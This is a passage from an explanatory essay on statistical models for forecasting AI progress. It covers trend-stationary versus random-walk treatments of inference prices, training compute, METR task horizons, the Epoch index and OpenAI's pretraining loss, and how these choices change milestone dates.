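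Temporary price cuts raise a different problem, because they can look permanent for months. The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its V3 model in December 2024 at $0.28 per million output tokens (pieces of text), and from February 2025 it charged $1.10. A series that records the lowest price ever offered for that level of performance would stay at $0.28 after the offer ended. If the underlying price were falling tenfold a year, other models would take about seven months to get from $1.10 to $0.28, and only then would the series return to its earlier trend.

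Using current list prices avoids this but creates another distortion. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that developers rarely change the prices of their older proprietary models, so those prices poorly reflect what the models now cost to run. It also finds that the lowest prices departed from a straight line around May 2024, perhaps because cheap open models forced competitors to cut their margins. Prices of open-weight models fell more slowly and more uniformly. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, which keeps margins low and makes these prices a better guide to costs.

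For running costs, it is reasonable to treat most of an algorithmic gain as lasting and most of a promotional discount as temporary, though price data alone can't separate the two. The choice of model matters less here than for the other series because the growth rate is so uncertain. If the annual algorithmic decline is between 1.54-fold and 6.75-fold, the total decline after three years ranges from about 4-fold to about 310-fold, before any new shocks.

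### Training compute and missing disclosure

Training compute doesn't accumulate, because developers choose it afresh for each run, within limits set by their chips and budget. A small run this year doesn't prevent a large one next year, and unusually large runs don't always raise the level of later ones. For example, DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than the trend of their time, mostly to simulate games, but other developers did not continue from that level. Epoch AI leaves both out of its preferred trend, in which compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Including them lowers its estimate for recent years to 3.3-fold a year.

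OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, is a more recent case. Many users found it disappointing, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how doubts about scaling then grew. Developers turned to smaller models and other ways of improving them, which they could do without giving up any chips.

Training compute probably resembles a random walk observed with noise. The developer's capacity limits the size of a run, and these limits move permanently. A lasting shock to capacity eventually constrains the largest run. Epoch AI finds that final training runs take only a minority of research compute, so a developer can protect its largest run in the short term by cutting experiments. Each run falls somewhere below the limits for reasons that mostly don't carry over to later runs, so only part of the surprise in an unusually large or small run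 should last.

Both models would also miss the slowdown when chip supply limits training compute, because one assumes a fixed trend line and the other a constant drift. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year and quarterly chip sales 2.5-fold a year, so the largest run's share of new capacity has doubled every year. At that rate, if the largest run used 3% of new capacity, the largest run five years later would need nearly all of it. Epoch AI notes that leading developers have grown faster than the world total by taking a larger share of chips, and that their growth will depend more directly on total production once that share is large. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic was still increasing its spending on compute 4-fold a year and OpenAI 3-fold.

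Public data on recent training runs are too sparse to measure how much of a shock persists. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected AI systems released up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed ones did not, including every closed system from 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about. Companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

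Costa argues that analysts can't treat the missing values as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. Closed models lead the field, so data are often missing for the models that matter most in estimating a frontier trend. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold growth a year would imply a run of nearly 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. The absence of such a run from the public record could mean that growth has slowed or that nobody has disclosed it.

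Analysts fill some gaps with estimates, but these can hide important shocks. For example, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, and labels the figure low-precision. This method assumes that Anthropic needed about as much compute as other developers to reach the same scores. If it had needed only half as much, the estimate would be twice the true value, and the compute series would omit the shock.

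## AI capability series

Compute and prices have natural units, but analysts have to infer capability from test results. Forecasters mostly rely on two series, METR's task horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen faster than the early trend lines implied. The series cover few models and have large measurement errors, so it is hard to tell whether the trend changed or lasting shocks accumulated.

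### Task horizons and the Epoch index

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, originally 170 of them, lasting from about a second to 30 hours. It then has each AI model attempt the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's task horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. Horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter but have grown at nearly the same pace.

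The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can draw on more benchmarks than the task horizon because it isn't tied to human working time, but its units are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Analysts usually fit straight lines to the untransformed index and to the logarithm of the task horizon.

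### METR's extrapolation and what followed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits a line to log task horizon against release date by least squares. This is the simplest kind of trend-stationary model, with independent deviations around a fixed line. The original version, from March 2025, estimated a doubling time of 212 days, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A later revision, which includes OpenAI's o3, estimates 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

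METR extrapolated the line to estimate when the task horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours. To get an interval for that date, it perturbed its data 10,000 times, for example by resampling the tasks, the runs or the models, or by adding noise to the human times. It refitted the line each time and recorded the new date. In the revised version, the central date is mid-2029 and the 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

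This interval covers uncertainty about the line fitted to past data, but not new shocks or a change in the trend. METR acknowledged this, and attributed most of its actual uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between its tasks and real work. It also considered stochastic models, which often give very wide intervals. It accepted that wide intervals might be appropriate for a long-term forecast, but left these models out of the paper.

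A second forecast, in an appendix, is in effect the central forecast of a random walk with drift. It starts from the 39-minute horizon measured for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and doubles it every 218 days, reaching one month after 4.8 years. The two methods agree closely because o1 was near the fitted line. If METR had started from o3, which it measured at 110 minutes in April 2025, and used a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast date would have been about December 2028, half a year earlier than the date from the fitted line.

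The next table extends the forecast from o1 to four later models and compares it with METR's measurements, in minutes. Version 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, uses a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Release | Forecast from o1 | Measured, version 1.0 | Measured, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 59 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 121 | 289 | 320 |
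| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 152 | not measured | 719 |

All four models beat the forecast. In version 1.0, the forecast was too low by about 0.7 doublings for o3 and GPT-5 and 1.3 for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6 it was too low by 2.2 doublings, though part of that gap comes from the change of version. METR had also estimated a doubling time of 143 days from 2024 models alone. At that rate, the forecasts would have been 218 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 310 for Opus 4.6, which are closer but still too low.

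A forecaster who kept the 218-day doubling time would have done better by restarting from the latest record. Starting from o3's 94 minutes gives a forecast of 135 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly the measured value. Starting from GPT-5 gives 195 minutes for Opus 4.5, much nearer the measured 289 than the original line's 121. This favours a model of changes over the original fixed line, but it is only two forecasts, and a steeper line would also have done better than the original.

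METR's current tasks can no longer measure the strongest models well. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The forecast from o1 did not reach 16 hours until the second half of 2027.

Analysts still extrapolate in much the same way. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a line to log task horizons, resamples the models 10,000 times and excludes any model with a measured horizon above 16 hours. Its uncertainty bands cover only variation between the selected models, so they too omit shocks with lasting effects. The cut-off can also flatten the line because, when two equally capable models score on either side of it, only the lower score is kept.

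### Measurement noise

METR's 95% intervals have usually extended a factor of about two above and below the estimate. The interval for Opus 4.5 was far wider, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. One of the task-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Errors of this kind make lasting shocks look temporary, as noise does in any random walk. But the published intervals overstate this problem, because much of the error is common to all the models. If METR's selection of two-hour tasks is unusually easy for AI, for example, every model's estimated horizon will be too long. An error that raises the logarithm of every horizon equally moves the whole line up without affecting the changes between models, so only the part of the error that differs from model to model looks like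 a temporary shock.

Model-specific errors can still be large, particularly for the newest systems. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excludes public tasks, mostly because the model did so well on a handful of research engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR's analysis also suggests that human times are noisy, with 80% of attempts within about a factor of three of a task's true length. In version 1.1, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

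This is a problem for a random walk forecast because it starts from the latest value, which is often the least reliable one in the record. The two figures for Opus 4.6 differ by 0.74 doublings. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, the difference would move every later forecast date by about three months.

### A record that cannot fall

METR and Epoch usually fit their trends to a frontier series, which includes a model only if it beats every earlier model. Such a series can't fall, so a model far ahead of a fixed trend keeps the record until the trend catches up, even if it has no effect on later models.

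Suppose developers release one model a quarter, and capability follows a fixed trend of half a doubling a quarter. The model in quarter two is 1.5 doublings above the trend, and all the others are on it.

| Quarter | Trend, in doublings | New model | Record | Record minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
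| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The shock disappears from new models after one quarter but takes three quarters to disappear from the record. An analyst who sees only the last column would conclude that shocks fade slowly.

Plotting only the record-setting models doesn't solve the problem. In the example, these are the models from quarters 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7. At the average rate of half a doubling a quarter, the record should rise by two doublings across the four-quarter gap, but it rises by only half a doubling. The squared difference from the expected change is 2.25 for that gap and averages 0.75 for the three one-quarter gaps. Under the earlier gap rule, lasting shocks make squared differences grow with the length of the gap, so this looks like a permanent variance of 0.5 a quarter, although the true value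 is zero. The bias arises because long gaps tend to follow outliers.

The effect is briefer when growth is faster: if task horizons double every 131 days, a model half a doubling ahead of the trend holds the record for only about two months. But METR doesn't test every model, and the gaps between records look longer when it misses one that would have set a record. Its May 2026 update listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measured horizon.

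The record also depends on the number of releases. If deviations are independent and normally distributed, the best of four comparable models is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the trend, and the best of eight is 1.42. Doubling the number of releases therefore raises the record slightly on average, even if the trend doesn't change.

### When the benchmark changes

Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR estimated the two trends from mostly the same models, so much of this apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks.

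Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1. The new horizons rise by 1.21 doublings for each doubling of the old ones, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of 165 days under version 1.0 would therefore become about 137 days under version 1.1, close to METR's figure.

An even stretch of the whole scale would enlarge the trend and the shocks in the same proportion, so it would not affect the choice between the trend-stationary and difference-stationary models. But the stretch in this revision depends mainly on the two GPT-4 versions. METR's January figures give a slope of 1.26 for all seven systems and 1.03 for the five newer ones alone. The revision is therefore closer to a downward shift for the older systems and a smaller upward shift for the newer ones.

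The GPT-4 horizons may have moved so much because they lie in a range where a small change in estimated ability changes the horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost linearly elsewhere. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain.

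The flat range can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. In version 1.0, the record horizon rose from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to 29 minutes in October 2024, almost entirely within the flat range. If ability had grown at a constant rate, horizons would have grown unusually fast during this period and then slowed. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth, and horizons have kept growing quickly well above 30 minutes, so the flat range can't explain the most recent results.

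Joining old and new measurements can also create what looks like a structural break. METR could not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its long trend combines their old values with new ones for later models. Because the new values for GPT-4 are lower than the old ones, the combined series rises less at the join and faster afterwards. The overall doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but the series became slightly less linear.

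New results can change the Epoch index's past values as well as extend the series. The index uses item response theory, and METR's paper notes that one system's score can depend on the results of others under this method, because it estimates abilities and difficulties jointly.

### Applying the gap rule to task horizons

The next table applies the gap rule to eleven models that set records, using version 1.0 horizons from METR's paper and its January 2026 comparison. The record horizon rose by 5.74 doublings in 986 days, so the estimated drift is 0.177 doublings a month. Each expected change is the drift multiplied by the gap.

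| Model | Release | Horizon, minutes | Gap, months | Change, doublings | Expected | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 18.2 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 29.0 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
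| o1 | Dec 2024 | 39.2 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 | 2.7 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 | 3.7 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 173 | 3.4 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

A line fitted to the squared differences has a slope of 0.044 per month and an intercept of 0.148. Taken literally, this fit implies that lasting shocks have a standard deviation of 0.21 doublings a month, or 0.73 a year, and that the noise in each horizon has a standard deviation of 0.27 doublings. This noise is about half what METR's usual intervals imply, which is plausible if much of the error those intervals cover is common to all models.

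But the slope has a standard error of 0.048, so the data are compatible with no lasting shocks. The result also depends on the two longest gaps, both from the slow period before mid-2024. If the record starts with GPT-4o instead, the drift rises to 0.27 doublings a month and the slope falls to −0.04, which is impossible for a variance. A change in the growth rate could therefore explain the positive slope just as well as lasting shocks could. The frontier effect may also have increased the slope.

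Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the shortest gap between releases, and its horizon was 67% longer. The rule treats this difference as noise because the releases were so close together. But the two companies had worked on these models for months, so part of the difference was probably real.

### Evidence of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared progress on four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's task horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that can bend upwards, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

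Epoch tested the curves with hindcasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead. To test how robust the ranking was, Epoch dropped individual observations or short blocks of them and checked whether another curve ranked first.

Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before answering, and other models fit these three measures best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the current growth rate precisely.

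WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in recent training. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them in training. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

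The broad conclusions held when Epoch repeated the analysis with mainline releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only record-setting models, and with daily values interpolated between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

The winning curve benefited from hindsight, however. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known that they would need a separate line. Perron's break dates for American output had the same advantage, since a change is much easier to model after it has been seen.

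All eight curves are also fixed functions of time, which Epoch fitted by ordinary least squares. The study shows that some of them fit better than a single straight line. Because none is a random walk, the study doesn't show whether any of them forecasts better than adding average growth to the latest value.

At least three processes could have produced the faster growth. The trend's slope may have changed once, when developers began training reasoning models. The drift may change continually, in which case the recent speedup is one of a continuing series of changes. Or the drift may be constant, and a run of positive shocks with lasting effects may have raised the series.

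A run of shocks around a constant drift could explain the growth in horizons from o1 to Opus 4.5. The version 1.0 horizon grew by 2.88 doublings over that period, compared with 1.71 at METR's long-run rate. With the variances from the gap rule, the difference between two horizons that far apart has a standard deviation of about 0.81 doublings, so growth would exceed its expected value by at least 1.17 doublings about 8% of the time. That probability is very uncertain because the variances are uncertain.

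These explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose a series grew by two doublings a year for many years and then by four in the latest year. If the slope has changed for good, the forecast for the next three years is 12 more doublings. If the extra two doublings were lasting shocks, it is about six. If the drift wanders, the forecast is between about six and about 12, depending on how much of the latest year's growth comes from the drift, and the interval is much wider. If the old fixed line still holds and the deviation fades within three years, the forecast is four.

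The case for a break is stronger because the acceleration has a known cause. Reasoning models arrived alongside more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, and more computing power per answer. Developers have kept using these methods, so there is reason to expect at least the higher level to last. The faster growth is less certain to last, because METR had already warned in its paper that such training might be a one-time boost from easy gains.

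In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the Epoch index's growth rate roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 but for Anthropic only in late 2025. The record across all companies followed OpenAI after the first change and Anthropic after the second. On this reading, each company had one break in its trend, perhaps when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. A forecaster who looked only at the overall record could mistake the change of leader for a general, continuing acceleration.

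### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, so lower values are better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two connected line segments to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

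This is also a trend-stationary model with one break. The break date was estimated from the same 13 values, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for the break. But a sevenfold change is hard to explain as scatter around the old trend line.

A backlog could instead explain the fall. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In that case much of the fall was a lasting shock to the level, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Two years at the old rate would account for a fall of only 0.044, well under half of the 0.117 implied by nine months at the new rate. But the old rate comes largely from the period when OpenAI was struggling, so it probably understates how much progress had built up.

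The data also contain a shock that faded. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but that GPT-4.5, the very large model of February 2025, had scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. The models between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 did worse because OpenAI returned to smaller models. A frontier series would have hidden this reversal because it would have kept GPT-4.5's score as the record for about a year. Mowshowitz cautioned that the sample was small and that a change in how the models split text into pieces may have affected the comparison.

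A break in pretraining loss need not mean a break in capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

In 2026 the measures diverged in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss departed from its trend but the Epoch index and METR's own capability index did not. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output. Predicting a similar break in capability from the break in loss would assume a link that neither index yet shows.

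## From a trend model to a forecast date

Forecasters often turn a trend into a date by choosing a threshold, such as a task horizon of one working month, and calculating when the series will first reach it, known as the crossing time. Lasting shocks make this date more uncertain, and if the latest value is off the trend, the choice of model also moves the central date. But for distant AI milestones, assumptions about whether growth will speed up matter more than either effect.

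### From doublings to years

If a threshold is D doublings above the present level and the series grows by b doublings a year, the expected wait is D/b years. If the series is one doubling lower than forecast at that point, it needs about another 1/b years to reach the threshold. The standard deviation of the crossing time is therefore roughly

(standard deviation of the level at the expected date) / b.

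The earlier series of seven yearly observations doubles twice a year, so an uncertainty of one doubling in its level becomes an uncertainty of half a year in the date. The next table converts the two models' forecast errors, with the growth rate estimated from the data, into errors in the date.

| Distance to threshold | Expected wait | SD of date, fitted line | SD of date, random walk with drift |
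|---|---|---|---|
| 6 doublings | 3 years | 0.39 years | 0.75 years |
| 20 doublings | 10 years | 0.67 years | 1.83 years |

Faster growth narrows the range of dates. Suppose the forecaster knows the drift of the random walk. If the drift is 4 doublings a year instead of 2, with shocks of the same size, the standard deviation of the date for the threshold 20 doublings away falls from 1.12 years to 0.40. The series reaches the threshold in half the time, so fewer shocks accumulate, and it makes up any shortfall twice as fast. In practice the gain may be smaller, since Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks.

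### The crossing time of a random walk

There is an exact result for a random walk whose shocks arrive continuously and whose drift the forecaster knows. The crossing time has an inverse Gaussian distribution, with

mean D/b and variance Ds²/b³,

where s² is the variance of one year's shocks. The square root of this variance equals s√(D/b), the standard deviation of the level at the expected date, divided by b. The rule of thumb therefore gives the right standard deviation in this case, but it says nothing about the shape of the distribution.

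The probability that the series has reached the threshold by time t is

Φ((bt − D)/(s√t)) + e^(2bD/s²) × Φ(−(bt + D)/(s√t)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term is the chance that the series is above the threshold at time t. The second is the chance that it has already crossed and fallen back. With D = 6, b = 2 and s² = 0.5, the two terms after three years are 50% and 4%. The chance of having crossed by the expected date is therefore 54%, and the median crossing time is slightly earlier, at 2.94 years.

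The distribution has a longer tail on the late side because bad shocks prolong the wait, giving further bad shocks time to arrive, whereas good shocks end it before more can arrive. In this example, the 90% interval runs from 2.1 to 4.1 years, or 0.9 years before the mean and 1.1 years after it.

Uncertainty about the drift lengthens the late tail of the forecast, because slower growth delays the date by more than equally faster growth brings it forward. A series with 20 doublings to go takes 10 years at 2 doublings a year, 8 years at 2.5, and 13.3 years at 1.5. When the analyst estimates the drift from seven observations, the 90% interval for reaching this threshold is about 7.5 to 13.9 years. Treating the date as normally distributed would give 7.0 to 13.0.

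If the drift might be zero or negative, some paths never reach the threshold, and the mean crossing time is infinite. A median, a few percentiles and the probability of not crossing by a given year are then more useful than a mean.

### When the latest value is ahead of the trend

The two models also give different central dates if the latest observation is unusually high. Suppose the first six of seven observations lie exactly on a line, and the seventh is one doubling above it. The thresholds in the next table are 6 and 20 doublings above that line's current value.

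| Forecast | Wait for nearer threshold | Wait for farther threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original line | 3.0 years | 10.0 years |
| Refitted line | 2.6 years | 9.3 years |
| Random walk, old drift | 2.5 years | 9.5 years |
| Random walk, re-estimated drift | 2.3 years | 8.8 years |

Starting the random walk from the higher value moves both dates half a year earlier, even with the old drift. Re-estimating the drift moves the date for the nearer threshold another 0.2 years earlier and the date for the farther one another 0.7. Refitting the line also raises its slope, which changes the date for the farther threshold by more than the half year from the random walk with its old drift.

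### Simulating each model

A Monte Carlo model simulates the future thousands of times with random draws and counts how many runs have crossed the threshold by each date. For the trend-stationary model, each run draws the line's height and slope once, then adds a new deviation to the line each year that doesn't carry over to the next. For the random walk, each run draws a drift once and starts from the latest observed value. Each year, it adds the drift and a new shock to the previous simulated value.

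In the next table, both models receive the same four shocks. Both start at zero and grow by 2 doublings a year, and the threshold is 6 doublings.

| Year | Shock | Trend-stationary | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | +0.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 |

The trend-stationary run crosses in year three because its first two bad years have no lasting effect. The random walk is still 1.1 doublings below the line in year three, so it crosses in year four.

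A yearly simulation can record a crossing up to a year late, so monthly steps are better. For the random walk, the monthly shocks should have a standard deviation of 0.71/√12, or about 0.20 doublings, so that their yearly sum has a standard deviation of 0.71. Independent deviations from a line keep their standard deviation of 0.5 at any step length, so more frequent releases give the trend-stationary series more chances to cross early. With monthly releases, a typical run first crosses one or two months before the line does.

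The models between the two extremes need only small changes. If deviations from the trend fade slowly, the run carries a share φ of each deviation into the next period. If the series is a random walk observed with noise, the run carries forward the permanent shocks but not the observation errors. It should also draw a value for the true starting level, which is unknown.

### Drawing a growth rate once per run

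Many forecasting models draw a growth rate at the start of each run and add no shocks afterwards, so each run follows a smooth path. The forecast dates still vary between runs and can look like the output of a random walk, but the uncertainty grows differently with the forecast horizon.

| Years ahead | Level SD, growth rate drawn once | Level SD, random walk with estimated drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
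| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 3.65 |

Drawing one growth rate for each run, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year, gives the same uncertainty as the random walk at three years, but too little at one year and too much at ten. Each run keeps its growth rate, so its deviation from the average path grows every year, whereas the independent shocks in a random walk partly cancel.

The two methods also respond very differently to new data. Suppose the threshold is 20 doublings away, and the series grows by 3 doublings in the first year instead of the expected 2. If each run has a fixed growth rate, only runs with a rate of 3 match the new observation, and they cross the threshold 6.7 years after the start. In the random walk, most of the extra growth is a one-off shock, so the drift estimate rises only to 2.14 doublings per year and the series crosses 8.9 years after the start. If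 the extra doubling were a temporary deviation from a trend whose slope the forecaster already knew, the forecast would stay at ten years.

### Averaging over the two models

A forecaster who can't choose between the models can use both. With equal weights, half the simulation runs follow the trend-stationary model from start to finish and half follow the random walk. Averaging the two models' simulated values within each run would understate the uncertainty, because their independent errors would partly cancel. Ten years ahead, the standard deviation of the level would be 1.94 doublings instead of the correct 2.75.

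For the threshold ten years away, the mixture's standard deviation is about 1.4 years, compared with 0.67 for the line and 1.83 for the random walk. The mixture has a sharp peak and long tails. The chance that the threshold has not been reached after 13 years is practically zero under the line and about 9% under the random walk. Under the mixture it is about 4%, almost all of which comes from the random walk.

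New data would change the weights slowly, so for several years the mixture would mostly reflect the forecaster's initial judgement. The forecast for next year has a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings under the line and 0.76 under the other model. If the next value exactly matches both central forecasts, the weight on the line rises only from 50% to 54%.

### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025, with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One version of the model extended METR's task-horizon trend. According to the group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, that version gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. About 10% of runs had subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes longer than the last, and the rest had exponential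 growth. The forecast is therefore a mixture over curve shapes, and the shape is fixed within each run.

In December 2025 the group replaced that model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the replacement, which still relies on METR's trend but relates it to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The new model allows for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up AI research. Its main early milestone is an Automated Coder, which can do all of an AI company's coding.

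As described, these models produce a spread of dates by giving each run different parameter settings. The descriptions don't mention lasting shocks that arrive during a run. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also describes a Monte Carlo simulation with parameters drawn from probability distributions.

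The forecasters adjust the results by hand. With Eli Lifland's settings, the December model's forecast for the Automated Coder had a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The 10th percentile was mid-2027. This kind of adjustment can widen the range enough to cover lasting shocks, but it doesn't separate them from errors in the model.

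### Curve shape against lasting shocks

The parameter for the curve's shape, d, is the time or effective compute that each doubling takes, as a fraction of what the previous doubling took. With d = 1, growth is exponential. With d below 1, doublings get easier, and the task horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. If the current doubling takes t₁ months, n doublings take

t₁(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months.

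The next table gives the wait in years when t₁ is 5 months. For simplicity, it treats progress as a function of time instead of effective compute. The last row is for a random walk with lasting shocks of 0.73 doublings a year, the very uncertain estimate from METR's task horizons.

| | 2.4 doublings away | 12 doublings away | 20 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait with d = 0.85 | 0.90 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
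| Wait with d = 0.92 | 0.94 | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Wait with d = 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 8.33 |
| Wait with d = 1.08 | 1.06 | 7.91 | 19.07 |
| SD from lasting shocks, d = 1 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

For a distant threshold, the trend's shape affects the forecast date much more than the shocks do. Changing d from 1 to 0.92, the median in the December model, makes the date for a threshold 20 doublings away more than four years earlier, whereas the shocks have a standard deviation of less than one year. One of the task-horizon paper's main authors likewise warned in a January 2026 note for METR that changing d alone can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on d's value.

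The ranking reverses for a threshold about a year away. The same change in d then moves the date by less than a month, but lasting shocks contribute a standard deviation of nearly four months.

Uncertainty about the threshold can also affect the forecast date more than the shocks do. dynomight reports in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* that the AI 2027 team considered required task horizons from roughly one month to ten years. The two ends of that range are about seven doublings apart, or nearly three years at 5 months per doubling.

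### titotal's criticisms and the replies

The blogger titotal criticised the AI 2027 model in June 2025. One objection was that many curves fit the past task horizons well but give very different forecasts. The AI Futures Project agreed with this, but disagreed that 45% was too much weight to give superexponential growth, and later said the weight should have been higher.

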